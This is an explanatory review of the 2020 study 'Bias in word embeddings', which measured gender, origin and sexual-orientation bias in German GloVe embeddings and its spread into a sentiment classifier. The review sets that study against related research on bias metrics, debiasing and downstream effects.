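# "Bias in word embeddings" (Papakyriakopoulos and co-authors, 2020): measurement, spread to classifiers, and mitigation

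## What word embeddings are and what the study set out to test

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. Software learns the numbers from the words that appear near that word in a large body of text, so words with similar uses get similar vectors. Search engines, translation tools and text classifiers have used these vectors as input. In *Bias in word embeddings* (2020), Orestis Papakyriakopoulos, Simon Hegelich, Juan Carlos Medina Serrano and Fabienne Marco asked whether embeddings learned from German text carry social bias, and what happens to that bias when other software uses them. They trained separate embeddings on German Wikipedia and political social media, and found bias by gender, origin and sexual orientation. A sentiment classifier, which labels words as positive or negative, reproduced the bias when trained on the embeddings. Correcting the classifier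 removed more of the bias than correcting the embeddings did. The study also found that biased embeddings were useful for detecting sexist comments.

"Bias in Word Embeddings" came from the political data science group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), where Hegelich was professor and Papakyriakopoulos a research associate. It was published on January 27, 2020, in the proceedings of FAT*, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing (pages 446–457). Papakyriakopoulos, Marco and Hegelich had given a talk called "Vectors against Social Discrimination" in Cologne in December 2018, according to a 2019 TUM publication list. Papakyriakopoulos completed a doctorate in computer science under Hegelich with the dissertation *Political Machines* (2020), then held a postdoc at Princeton and a research job at Sony, and has been Professor of Societal Computing in Munich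 since 2024. TUM's profile page lists the 2020 study first among Papakyriakopoulos's key publications. The university's record of the paper showed 93 Scopus citations on July 28, 2026.

### How a program learns a word's vector

Word embeddings rest on the observation that words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts. Bryson (2017), in *faq for our semantics paper*, illustrates this with the phrase "I need to go home and feed my", which can continue with "cat" or "dog" but is unlikely to continue with "justice". The vectors for "cat" and "dog" are similar because the same words surround them, even if the two words never appear together.

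The study used GloVe, a method from 2014 that starts by counting. A program moves through the text and records, for every pair of words i and j, how often j turns up within a few words of i. Call that count X(i, j). The program then gives every word a vector of random numbers and adjusts all the vectors together until, as nearly as possible,

w(i) · c(j) + b(i) + d(j) = log X(i, j)

Here w(i) is the vector for word i, and c(j) is a second vector for word j, used when it is a neighbor. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. The constants b(i) and d(j) account for how common each word is. Rare pairs get less weight in the fitting because a count of one or two is mostly noise.

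Some simple algebra shows where social bias can enter. Write the equation for man and again for woman, with the same neighbor word k both times, and subtract the second from the first:

(w(man) − w(woman)) · c(k) = log [X(man, k) / X(woman, k)] + a constant

So the difference between the two vectors reflects which words appear more often near "man" than near "woman" in the text. Words like "beard" and "pregnancy" affect this difference, and so do "engineer" and "nurse" if the writers of the text mention men and women unequally around them. The arithmetic doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of association. An explainer on GloVe from HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, likewise attributes the gender and racial biases of embeddings to the mechanism that lets them capture meaning.

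A word's vector draws on all the contexts in which the word occurs, so an embedding is more than a table of which words appear together. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", because people tend to leave the expected case unsaid. Counting those pairs would suggest that nurse is a male word, but in the embedding the paper examines, nurse lies closer to female words.

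"Closer" here usually means a higher cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (length of u × length of v)

The result runs from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for perpendicular ones, to 1 for the same direction. Take three invented vectors of two numbers each: nurse = (3, 4), woman = (5, 12) and man = (12, 5). Their lengths are 5, 13 and 13. For nurse and woman, the products add up to 3 × 5 + 4 × 12 = 63, and 63 / (5 × 13) is about 0.97. For nurse and man, they add up to 3 × 12 + 4 × 5 = 56, and 56 / (5 × 13) is about 0.86. Nurse is close to both words because all three refer to people, but the gap of 0.11 suggests bias. Most measures in this literature, including the one in the study, start from a gap of this kind. Real embeddings differ from the example mainly in size, typically using a few hundred numbers per word.

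GloVe produces static embeddings, in which a word has the same vector in every sentence. The German word *Bank* can mean a bench or a financial institution, and GloVe blends both meanings into one vector. Later language models such as BERT and the GPT series compute contextual embeddings, which give each occurrence of a word a new vector that depends on the sentence around it. Papakyriakopoulos and co-authors regard the static quality of embeddings like GloVe's as part of the social problem. They object that embeddings end up "assigning static properties to social groups and individuals" (quoted in Adrian Colyer's 2020 blog summary, also titled *Bias in word embeddings*). When a writer links a group with crime in an article, readers can weigh or dispute the link in its context, but the vector retains the link without that context.

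Static embeddings are now the older technology, and results about them do not necessarily apply to language models. But they are still used, and the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, argued in a research note that their risks are still relevant and that excitement over large language models could lead people to overlook those risks.

### The two earlier results behind the study

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied an embedding that other researchers had trained on Google News. It represented each of three million English words and phrases as 300 numbers. People already knew that arithmetic on such vectors could solve analogies. For example, subtracting *man* from *king* and adding *woman* gives a vector closest to *queen*. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that replacing *king* with *computer programmer* gave *homemaker*, and that the same procedure paired *father* and *doctor* with *mother*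 and *nurse*, even though professional journalists had written the training text.

They also ranked occupations along a gender direction, which is the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he". Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the female end, and maestro, skipper and protege were at the male end. To check whether these patterns matched stereotypes people hold, they asked ten crowd workers in the United States to judge each analogy. The workers agreed that many reflected common gender stereotypes.

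Some of the bias was indirect. "Receptionist" lay much closer to "softball" than to "football", although none of the three words refers to a gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues estimated that gender accounted for 67% of the association between "receptionist" and "softball". The figure for "pitcher" was about zero, which makes sense because pitchers play softball.

To reduce bias, Bolukbasi and colleagues separated gender-specific words, such as brother and businesswoman, from gender-neutral ones, such as nurse and shoes. They used pairs like she and he or mother and father to find the part of the space that captures gender, then removed that part from the neutral words only. In the invented example above, nurse scaled to length 1 is (0.6, 0.8). The difference between man and woman points along (1, −1), and the component of nurse in that direction is (−0.1, 0.1). Subtracting it leaves (0.7, 0.7),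 which has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with both man and woman. Brother keeps its gender component because being male is part of what the word means. Removing one of 300 dimensions leaves nearly everything else about nurse intact, and Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that the altered embedding still did well on standard tests of word similarity and analogy.

Papakyriakopoulos and co-authors later applied the same geometry to a sentiment direction, running from negative words to positive ones. How much the procedure achieves is still disputed. Ten years after the original paper, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) write in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* that it is unclear which aspects of bias these methods remove and how much they damage the embedding.

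The second result drew on the Implicit Association Test from psychology, in which people sort words into categories under time pressure. They respond faster when the categories assigned to the same response key seem alike to them. Psychologists use the difference in speed to measure associations that people may not report or even notice. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan adapted the test for embeddings as the Word Embedding Association Test, which uses cosine similarity instead of reaction time.

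The test needs two sets of target words, say career words X and family words Y, and two sets of attribute words, say male words A and female words B. For each target word w it computes

s(w, A, B) = average cosine similarity of w with the words in A − average cosine similarity of w with the words in B

A positive score for "office" means it is closer to the male words. The overall statistic is the sum of the scores for the words in X minus the sum for those in Y. To test whether chance could produce so large a value, the researcher repeatedly shuffles the target words between X and Y and counts how often a random split gives a value at least as large.

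*Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet and colleagues, 2018) summarizes the finding that embeddings trained on large public collections of text consistently reproduced human biases that psychologists had documented. The embeddings associated female words with family and male words with careers. Names common among African Americans were closer to unpleasant words than names common among European Americans were.

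Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, object that the test averages many similarities and then treats each average as a single observation, which hides the variation between individual words. With word lists this short, they could get similar results from simulated data built to contain no such bias. This is a reason to distrust a single score, even a highly significant one, but it weakens the evidence less when a pattern recurs across many word lists and many bodies of text.

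### What the study means by bias

In machine learning, "bias" can simply mean the prior information a system needs to make any prediction. Papakyriakopoulos and co-authors use the word in a social sense, calling an embedding biased when it relates comparable groups unequally to the same concept. They divide this bias into stereotypes, which tie a group to roles or traits, and prejudice, which ties a group to positive or negative feeling. An embedding contains a stereotype, for example, when the vector for a profession is closer to "woman" than to "man". The career and family test above detects a stereotype, and the test with names and unpleasant words detects prejudice.

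Stereotypes and prejudice can occur separately. The study's embeddings related homosexual people to hairdressing and art, which is a stereotype without much hostility, and also to negative sentiment, which is prejudice whatever the profession. The distinction mattered when comparing the two bodies of text, because Wikipedia showed stronger stereotypes and social media showed stronger prejudice.

On this definition, an association can be statistically accurate and still count as bias. If most police officers are men, an embedding that places the profession nearer to "man" reflects a fact about the police. Colyer defends the definition by citing David Hume's warning against inferring what ought to be from what is. Training text describes the world as it is, or at least as people write about it, and a system that acts on that description helps keep the world that way. The argument works well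 for a system that ranks job applicants. It has less force for a historian studying how newspapers wrote about women, for whom the "biased" vector is the correct one. Whether an association does harm therefore depends on how the embedding is used, which can't be determined from cosine similarities alone.

In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) raised a similar objection to the whole field. They read 146 papers on bias in language technology, including the study by Papakyriakopoulos and co-authors; 54 of the papers were about embeddings. They argue that calling a system biased is a moral judgment, yet authors often don't say what the harm is, how it comes about or who suffers it. In 23 of the papers, they found only a vague motivation or none.

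Blodgett and colleagues also distinguish between allocational harm, where a system hands out jobs, credit or other goods unfairly, and representational harm, where it demeans a group, stereotypes it or leaves it out. Thirty papers gave allocational harm as a reason for the research, but only four offered a technique for measuring or reducing it. Authors writing about embeddings were especially likely to justify their work by downstream harms they never measured, and Blodgett and colleagues quote Bolukbasi's paper as one example. The criticism seems fair, because Bolukbasi and colleagues described a search engine that ranks John's web page above Mary's, on the grounds that the embedding puts male names nearer to computer science, only as a hypothetical case.

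Part of this criticism does not apply to the 2020 study. Blodgett and colleagues classed its motivation under allocational harm and stereotyping, not as vague. The study identifies the groups of concern, and it goes further than Bolukbasi by training a classifier on the embeddings and measuring the classifier's output.

The study does worse at matching its method to its motive. Blodgett and colleagues classified its techniques under stereotyping and "questionable correlations", their term for links between a system's behavior and language typical of particular groups. They found four papers with a technique for allocational harm, and this study is not among them. One of the four, *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi, 2019), examined a classifier that predicts people's occupations, which is at least close to a hiring decision. Papakyriakopoulos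 and co-authors tested whether a first name received a positive or negative sentiment score. A lower score for Turkish names than for German ones is a representational harm, and Blodgett and colleagues insist that such harms matter in their own right. But the experiment involved no decisions about jobs or loans, so Papakyriakopoulos and co-authors are predicting an effect they did not measure when they write that biased embeddings lead to "socially discriminative decisions".

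## How the study measured bias in German text

Papakyriakopoulos and co-authors trained one set of GloVe vectors on all of German Wikipedia and another on Facebook and Twitter content about Germany's six main political parties. Wikipedia's editors aim for a neutral tone and write many biographies, while people who post about political parties argue, praise and insult.

Papakyriakopoulos and co-authors trained both sets of embeddings themselves, so they could use the same algorithm on each. This kept the comparison consistent, because the choice of algorithm affects the amount of measured bias. Researchers who work with large, general text collections usually download ready-made embeddings instead, according to *A systematic review of bias detection methods for non-English word embeddings* (Puttick, Ikae and colleagues, 2025), which covers 32 studies.

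Lauscher and Glavaš (2019), in *Are We Consistently Biased?*, compared four algorithms on English Wikipedia, using the word lists of the Word Embedding Association Test. They reported effect sizes, each calculated as the difference between the average scores of the two sets of target words, divided by the standard deviation of all the target words' scores. Zero means no difference, and the maximum is 2 when the two sets are the same size. On the three tests that compare European American and African American names, GloVe's effect sizes were 1.16, 1.36 and 1.40. Two other common algorithms, CBOW and fastText, had slightly negative effect sizes, none statistically significant.

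A researcher who used fastText could have found no racial prejudice in the same text. The 2020 study used only GloVe, and its findings about prejudice may depend partly on that choice.

### Putting both sets of vectors in one space

GloVe starts from random numbers, so a word's coordinates in one training run are unrelated to its coordinates in another. If *Arzt* (doctor) is at (3, 4) in the Wikipedia vectors and at (−4, 3) in the social media vectors, the whole space may have turned by 90 degrees. Papakyriakopoulos and co-authors therefore looked for a matrix that maps all the words of one space into the other with as little displacement as possible. Colyer writes that because this map is linear, the normalized distances between words do not change, and neither does the bias.

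That holds for only some linear maps. Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve the angles between vectors, but a map that stretches one direction more than another does not. For example, doubling the first number of every vector is a linear map. Applied to the invented vectors from the previous section, nurse = (3, 4), woman = (5, 12) and man = (12, 5), it lowers the cosine similarity of nurse and woman from 0.97 to 0.96 and raises that of nurse and man from 0.86 to 0.93. This narrows the gap from 0.11 to 0.03.

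Lauscher and Glavaš avoided this problem when they aligned embeddings of different languages. They translated the 5,000 most frequent English words and looked for the orthogonal matrix W that minimizes the distance between XW and Y, where X holds the vectors of the words in one language and Y holds those of their translations. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects the space without stretching it, so it preserves angles. With two German collections, each pair could be the same word in both. Colyer says that the study's map was linear, but not whether it preserved angles.

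A bias score uses similarities between words in the same embedding space, so a researcher can compute it separately for Wikipedia and social media and compare the two numbers without mapping one space onto the other. The map matters only when a single calculation uses vectors from both spaces, and the resulting score then describes neither space on its own. In Lauscher and Glavaš's tests, the average effect was 1.56 for English and 0.92 for German, but 1.09 when they took the target words from English and the attribute words from German. A score that combined *Mann* (man) from Wikipedia with *Arzt* (doctor) from social media would have the same problem.

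### A bias score for a language with two words for "doctor"

The simplest bias score for an English word such as "doctor" is its similarity to "man" minus its similarity to "woman". German has two words, *Arzt* for a male doctor and *Ärztin* for a female one, and the words around them also differ, as in *ein junger Arzt* and *eine junge Ärztin*. GloVe counts neighboring words, so *Arzt* ends up near *Mann* partly because both take masculine articles, adjective endings and pronouns. The English score would count this grammatical effect as a stereotype about doctors.

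Papakyriakopoulos and co-authors compared matching pairs instead, *Mann* with *Arzt* and *Frau* (woman) with *Ärztin*. Puttick and colleagues give the formula for gender and occupations as

B = average of | cos(x(m), a(m)) − cos(x(f), a(f)) |

Here x(m) and x(f) are a gender pair, such as *Mann* and *Frau*, and a(m) and a(f) are the male and female forms of a job title. The average covers every combination of a gender pair and a job pair, with job titles taken from a list of 1,600 professions.

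Some invented similarities show how it works:

| Profession | *Mann* with the male form | *Frau* with the female form | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Arzt* / *Ärztin* (doctor) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| *Pfleger* / *Pflegerin* (nurse) | 0.30 | 0.41 | −0.11 |

B is the average of 0.05 and 0.11, which is 0.08. If the similarity between *Frau* and *Arzt* were 0.36, the English procedure, applied to *Arzt* alone, would give 0.52 − 0.36 = 0.16, more than three times the 0.05 gap for the pair.

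The absolute value keeps opposite gaps from canceling out. With the signs left in, the average would be −0.03, which understates the bias in both jobs. But B is the same for a stereotype and its reverse, so an embedding that tied nursing to men and medicine to women just as strongly would also score 0.08. The signed gap, which is the form Colyer describes, is needed to show which group a profession leans toward.

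The study's abstract presents this as a new technique for gendered languages, but Zhou and colleagues had introduced a similar measure for Spanish and French in 2019. As Puttick and colleagues describe it, the earlier measure adds up the associations of all the masculine job titles and all the feminine ones, then compares the two totals. A bias toward men in one job can therefore offset a bias toward women in another. The 2020 study's score avoids this by measuring each job separately.

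A measure that Zhao and colleagues published in 2020 is even closer. Puttick and colleagues say it differs mainly in using distance, defined as 1 minus cosine similarity. But the two scores are the same, because for cosine similarities p and q, (1 − p) − (1 − q) equals q − p, which has the same absolute value as p − q. Zhao and colleagues used a shorter list of 257 job pairs.

To measure prejudice, Papakyriakopoulos and co-authors replaced the job titles with pairs of positive and negative words from a sentiment list by Remus and colleagues (2010). The formula printed by Puttick and colleagues doesn't fit this case well. Taken literally, it would compare the similarity between "man" and "good" with the similarity between "woman" and "bad". If "man" and "woman" each had a similarity of 0.30 with "good" and 0.20 with "bad", the result would be 0.10, although the embedding treats them alike.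 A sensible score would compare both groups on the same word, which here gives zero. Puttick and colleagues say that the study's own definition is more general than the version they print, so the problem is probably in their summary.

### What the embeddings associated with each group

The embeddings showed familiar gender associations, with nursing and secretarial work closer to women, and policemen and commanders closer to men. Germans were close to words for charm, passion, cooperation and union, and foreigners to words about immigration, law and crime. The embeddings tied homosexual people to hairdressing, art and negative words, and heterosexual people to blue-collar jobs, science and positive words.

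The results for gender are the easiest to interpret, because *Mann* (man) and *Frau* (woman) are ordinary words with similar uses. *Ausländer* (foreigner) is also a legal category, and writers tend to use it when discussing a person's status. Words about immigration and law would probably be close to it even if no writer were hostile. The association with crime is better evidence of prejudice.

"Heterosexual" raises a different problem, since people seldom use the word unless they are writing about sexuality. The score compares two similarities, so a job with a similarity of 0.03 to "heterosexual" and 0.01 to "homosexual" counts as leaning toward heterosexual people, even though it is almost unrelated to either word. The result for science may mean only that the texts rarely mention gay scientists.

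Puttick and colleagues also find it unclear what the study means by "population", its term for the comparison of Germans with foreigners. It could refer to nationality, ethnicity or migration. Their own review calls this part of the study "ethnicity" in one place and "nationality" in another. The difference matters in Germany, where a citizen with Turkish grandparents is not legally a foreigner but may face the same prejudice.

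First names avoid some of this ambiguity. Wambsganss and colleagues (2022), in *Bias at a Second Glance*, tested three German language models. Two of them, GermanBERT and German GPT-2, generally associated native names more strongly than foreign names with pleasant words; the average effect sizes were 1.25 and 1.75. The researchers measured this before training the models further on student peer reviews, in which they had found no pervasive bias. This supports the 2020 result on origin with different words and newer models, and suggests that the result depends on the kind of text.

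Fewer studies can be compared with the findings on sexual orientation. Of the 32 studies that Puttick and colleagues reviewed, 31 dealt with gender but only four with sexual orientation. Of those four, only the 2020 study used static embeddings. The other three examined language models, as does later work such as *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (2026).

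### Wikipedia and social media compared

The study found stronger stereotypes in Wikipedia and stronger prejudice in social media, which is plausible. An encyclopedia describes who held which job, often in biographies of men, but its editors remove openly hostile language. Political posts discuss careers less and judge groups more openly.

Lauscher and Glavaš made a similar comparison with GloVe vectors from Wikipedia and from a collection of tweets, using the English tests. They found less bias in the tweets, which surprised them. Their effect sizes can be sorted by the study's two categories:

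| Test | Type | Wikipedia | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female names; career and family | Stereotype | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Math and arts; male and female words | Stereotype | 1.2 | −0.2 (not significant) |
| European American and African American names; pleasant and unpleasant words (three versions) | Prejudice | 1.2, 1.4, 1.4 | 1.1, 1.2, 1.2 |
| Older and younger people's names; pleasant and unpleasant words | Prejudice | 1.2 | 0.8 (not significant) |

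The stereotype rows match the German study, but the prejudice rows do not, since prejudice was somewhat weaker in the tweets, though only slightly for ethnic names. Both results could be correct. Lauscher and Glavaš's tweets were not collected around political parties, and arguments about immigration could easily make language about foreigners more hostile. In that case, the 2020 finding applies to political social media in Germany and shouldn't be extended to social media in general.

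Lauscher and Glavaš also tested German Wikipedia, this time with fastText. The career and family stereotype was strong, at 1.59, but the test that relates math and arts to gender gave 0.46, and the one for science and arts gave 0.05. Neither of these two results was significant, whereas both tests gave 1.30 in English. They concluded that German texts are less biased. Grammar may partly explain the difference, because algebra and geometry are feminine nouns in German and dance is masculine. If feminine nouns are closer to female words purely because of grammar, this could hide a stereotype that links math with men. Lauscher and Glavaš included both forms of words such as *Freund* and *Freundin* (male and female friend), but a noun like *Algebra* has only one gender.

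### How grammar and word frequency affect the scores

In *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, McCurdy and Serbetci (2020) measured the size of the grammatical effect. To keep the content comparable, they used film subtitles that exist in German, Spanish, Dutch and English, and trained ten embeddings for each language and version of the text. They then compared the career and family stereotype with a test on object nouns such as "moon" and "sun". The moon is masculine in German and feminine in Spanish, and the sun is the reverse, so any consistent link with men or women must come from the grammar. The grammatical link was stronger than the stereotype.

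Sabbaghi and Caliskan (2022) separated the two effects in a similar way for five languages, including German. According to Puttick and colleagues, Sabbaghi and Caliskan also pointed out that such tests usually assume two grammatical genders and overlook the neuter, even though the German word for "girl", *Mädchen*, is neuter.

The study's paired score cancels the effect of grammar by subtraction only if matching gender adds the same amount to the similarity of *Mann* and *Arzt* as to that of *Frau* and *Ärztin*. These amounts may not be equal, because masculine titles can also refer to people in general, as when *Ärzte* means doctors of either sex, whereas *Ärztin* always refers to a woman. This could bring *Ärztin* closer to *Frau* than *Arzt* is to *Mann*.

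Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020), in *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, found an imbalance of this kind in a German BERT model. They measured how much a job title changed the probability of male and female words in sentences such as "she works as a teacher", where the title's gender matched the person's. They compared mostly female, mostly male and balanced jobs. In one group, the average association was 2.14 for female words and 1.36 for male words. All three groups followed the same pattern, so the researchers concluded that the scores did not capture social bias.

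The imbalance was found in BERT with a measure other than cosine similarity, so it may not apply to the study's GloVe embeddings. If a similar imbalance added 0.05 to every female pair in those embeddings, B would be 0.05 even if the text contained no stereotypes. This shift would affect all professions equally, so it wouldn't change their order and can't explain why nursing leaned toward women and policing toward men. The lists of professions are therefore more trustworthy than the total amount of bias.

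Word frequency creates a related problem because many female job titles are rare. In *Do gender neutral affixes naturally reduce gender bias in static word embeddings?*, Wagner and Zarrieß (2022) studied German role nouns, which are words for people by occupation or activity. Puttick and colleagues report that the study's list, drawn from a historical text archive, contained 636 male and 128 female forms, and that only 71 nouns occurred in both. GloVe has few contexts to learn from when a word is rare, so the word's vector contains more noise. Puttick and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that the Word Embedding Association Test is sensitive to word frequency, and a 2019 paper in which Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that both this test and Bolukbasi's measure tend to overestimate bias.

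Taking absolute values makes the noise worse because random errors no longer cancel. Errors of +0.04 and −0.04, for example, average to 0.04 instead of zero. A collection with fewer examples of each job title can therefore receive a higher B without being more biased, which is a concern when comparing all of Wikipedia with posts about six parties. One remedy would be to compute the same score for unrelated word pairs of similar frequency and subtract it from B.

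These objections concern bias measured in the vectors. Papakyriakopoulos and co-authors also trained a sentiment classifier on these vectors. Puttick and colleagues overlook this classifier when they write that only one paper in their collection, by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, considered bias in a downstream task (a practical use of the embeddings).

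## How bias passed from the embeddings into a sentiment classifier

After training the sentiment classifier, Papakyriakopoulos and co-authors tested it on the vectors of first names. They expected an unbiased classifier to score every name at zero, since a name expresses no opinion. According to Colyer, they chose stereotypical first names for nine groups (German, Turkish, Polish, Italian, Greek, French, US American, Russian and Arabic) and also compared men's names with women's. The classifier gave German names positive scores and foreign names negative ones. The difference between men and women in the embeddings was "diffused unaltered" into the classifier.

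Colyer's summary gives the direction of these results, but not the scores, the classifier's accuracy or the number of names tested. It also reports the foreign groups together, so it's unclear whether French names scored as badly as Arabic ones. The test did not cover sexual orientation, presumably because first names don't indicate it. The study's evidence for bias diffusion, its term for bias passing into a model trained on the embeddings, is therefore limited to sexism and xenophobia.

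### How a linear classifier scores a name

The classifier was a linear support vector machine. It gives a word with vector v the score

score(v) = w · v + b

where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. A score above zero means "positive". Training sets w and b so that the labeled positive and negative words fall on opposite sides of zero, with as wide a gap between them as possible.

Suppose the training data contains only two words, a positive one at (3, 1) and a negative one at (1, 3). The widest gap between them comes from setting w = (0.5, −0.5) and b = 0, which scores the words 1 and −1. A name at (4, 3) then scores 0.5 and a name at (3, 4) scores −0.5, although the training data contained no names.

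The weights w in this example are a quarter of the difference between the two training vectors, so a name's score is a quarter of the difference between its dot product with the positive word and its dot product with the negative word. With thousands of training words, w is still a weighted sum of positive vectors minus a weighted sum of negative ones. The classifier therefore in effect computes another version of the prejudice score from the previous section, using dot products instead of cosine similarities. Names close to positive words in the embeddings are likely to score higher in the classifier too.

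Zero is a questionable neutral point, though. If the training list has only positive and negative words, it doesn't determine where neutral words should fall. Adding 1 to b in the example would raise the two names' scores to 1.5 and 0.5, making both positive but leaving the gap between them at 1. The gap between German and foreign names is therefore better evidence of bias than one group scoring above zero and the other below.

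### The same test in English

In 2017, Robyn Speer built a classifier of the same kind for *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, a tutorial from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge about words. Speer took ready-made GloVe vectors for 1.9 million English words and a standard list of positive and negative words, trained a simple linear classifier on 90% of the list, and tested it on the rest. It labeled 95% of the test words correctly.

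The score is the log probability that a word is positive minus the log probability that it is negative. For a sentence, Speer averaged the scores of the words:

| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| Let's go get Italian food | 2.04 |
| Let's go get Chinese food | 1.41 |
| Let's go get Mexican food | 0.39 |
| My name is Emily | 2.23 |
| My name is Heather | 1.40 |
| My name is Yvette | 0.98 |
| My name is Shaniqua | −0.47 |

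Averaging over the words in a sentence makes the effect of a name look smaller than it is. The sentences about Emily and Shaniqua share three of their four words, so a difference of 2.70 between the sentences means the names differ by about 10.8. That is slightly larger than the gap between the test words "handily" (2.3) and "unpopular" (−7.9).

Two names are weak evidence, and some pairs show the opposite pattern, such as "Mohammed" (0.83) and "Hank" (0.39). Speer therefore compared 153 names in four groups, which the tutorial labels white, Black, Hispanic and Arab/Muslim. Differences this large between the groups would arise by chance about once in eight million tries. Group membership accounted for 21% of the variation in scores, and the rest was variation among names within the same group. The average scores clearly differ between groups, but a name's group is a poor predictor of its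 score.

This problem did not show up in the 95% accuracy because the test words came from the same sentiment list as the training words. Speer also added 800 neutral words to the training data, with a strong weight on predicting neutral, but the results barely changed. Leaving out neutral words therefore did not fully explain the gap between groups in English.

English results don't automatically carry over to German, so it was worth testing names in German too. SocietyByte's *When Mehmet and Peter are not the same* (2021), an article about research on names in German word vectors, reports that Italian and Swedish vectors also contained bias, but the forms of bias varied between languages.

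### What the study proved

"Bias in word embeddings" claims in its abstract to "prove that existing biases are transferred to further machine learning models". The study's design supports a causal claim. There is no reason for a sentiment list to include first names, so whatever the classifier learned about Turkish or German names must have come from their vectors. In a sentiment system trained on labeled reviews or posts, prejudice could also enter through the labels.

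The proof covers only one kind of classifier, which reads a single word at a time and computes a weighted sum. This example proves that bias can pass from embeddings to a classifier, but not that it usually does, or that it arrives "unchanged", which is what Papakyriakopoulos and co-authors write about algorithms in general. A system that reads whole sentences combines a name's vector with many others, and its training may strengthen, weaken or remove the name's effect.

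Some evidence suggests that bias also passes into more complex systems. *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (2019) tested models that judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers built 2.1 million sentence pairs from 32 words for nationalities, such as "French", and 26 words such as "good" and "evil". Someone's nationality implies nothing about whether they are evil, so the right answer was always "neither". Models using GloVe and ELMo embeddings gave the wrong answer for roughly a quarter of the pairs. Some of these errors could be ordinary mistakes rather than signs of bias, but the test shows that errors about nationality occur in systems much closer to practical use than a classifier of single words.

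### Does more bias in the vectors mean more bias in applications?

Intrinsic measures assess bias in the vectors, while extrinsic measures assess bias in the output of a system that uses them. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, examined whether the two are correlated. They trained English and Spanish embeddings with the word2vec and fastText algorithms, then deliberately made the embeddings more or less biased.

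The researchers altered the embeddings in two ways. They removed up to 5% of the training text to make sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" rarer or more common relative to "He was a talented housekeeper". They also adjusted the finished vectors, for example by moving "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or further apart. After each change, they ran the Word Embedding Association Test and trained a system on the altered embeddings, either to identify whom a pronoun referred to or to detect hate speech. They then compared the systems' errors across groups, using precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that the system finds).

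Across hundreds of models, the researchers found no reliable correlation. The closest was a moderate positive correlation in pronoun resolution with word2vec, but fastText showed none on the same task. In English hate speech detection, recall correlated positively with the test score when the researchers moved the vectors and negatively when they changed the training text. In the Spanish experiments, a test of bias against migrants based on first names also showed no general trend.

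The hate speech systems also differed with unaltered embeddings, and changing the algorithm reversed the direction of the bias. With fastText, precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than for hate speech against women, while with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

These results are compatible with the name test because the two experiments tested different things. Papakyriakopoulos and co-authors measured how close groups are to positive and negative words, then trained a classifier on positive and negative words. Both steps use the same association, and nothing else affects the score. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues often compared associations with little direct connection, such as how close women are to family words and how well a system detects abuse aimed at women. Their systems also learned from labeled sentences, which contain patterns of their own. The correlation was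 clearest in pronoun resolution, where the embedding test and the task both involve common career words. This fits the idea that bias transfers most predictably when the application uses the association that the researcher measured.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier research confirming that debiasing embeddings reduces bias in applications. They didn't cite the 2020 study, which had found some reduction in its sentiment classifier. Their paper should have discussed this result, though one positive case would not have changed their conclusion.

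In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) distinguish between a model associating a group with bad things and a model working less well for people in that group. They found no correlation between measures of these two problems across widely used language models, and they use an imaginary sentiment classifier to explain why.

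Their imaginary population has four groups, which can be called northerners, easterners, southerners and westerners. Each group uses four words equally often: a positive word, a neutral word, a negative word, and the name of another group, which it uses negatively. Southerners use "northern" this way, so a classifier trained on this language learns that the word is negative. Removing that association makes the classifier less accurate for southerners, because half of their negative remarks consist of this word. It doesn't improve accuracy for northerners, because they never use the word.

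The argument depends on the assumption that people use the words for their own group no more often than others do, and in the same way. Cabello and colleagues find little support in social science for the opposite assumption. First names may be an exception, since people called Mehmet write "Mehmet" in their signatures and job applications. If a system processes those texts and scores the name as negative, it mainly harms people with that name. The 2020 name test did not measure this effect because the classifier was given only names, not texts written by people with those names.

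Studies of hate speech detection disagree about whether bias in the model makes much difference. *Thesis Distillation* (Elsafoury, 2023) summarizes doctoral research which concluded that bias in language models does affect hate speech detection, including its fairness. The safest conclusion is that anyone who wants to know whether an application is biased has to test the application itself, because a low bias score for its embeddings is not enough to show that it is unbiased.

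### Later tests, and another explanation for the name effect

Later researchers tested whole sentences, usually by changing one detail and comparing the scores. Jentzsch and Turan (2023) compared how BERT models rated male and female versions of the same text. *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez, 2023) covered German, English, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. One German pair is *Das Gespräch mit ihm war irritierend* and *Das Gespräch mit ihr war irritierend* (the conversation with him, or with her, was irritating). An unbiased system should give both sentences the same score.

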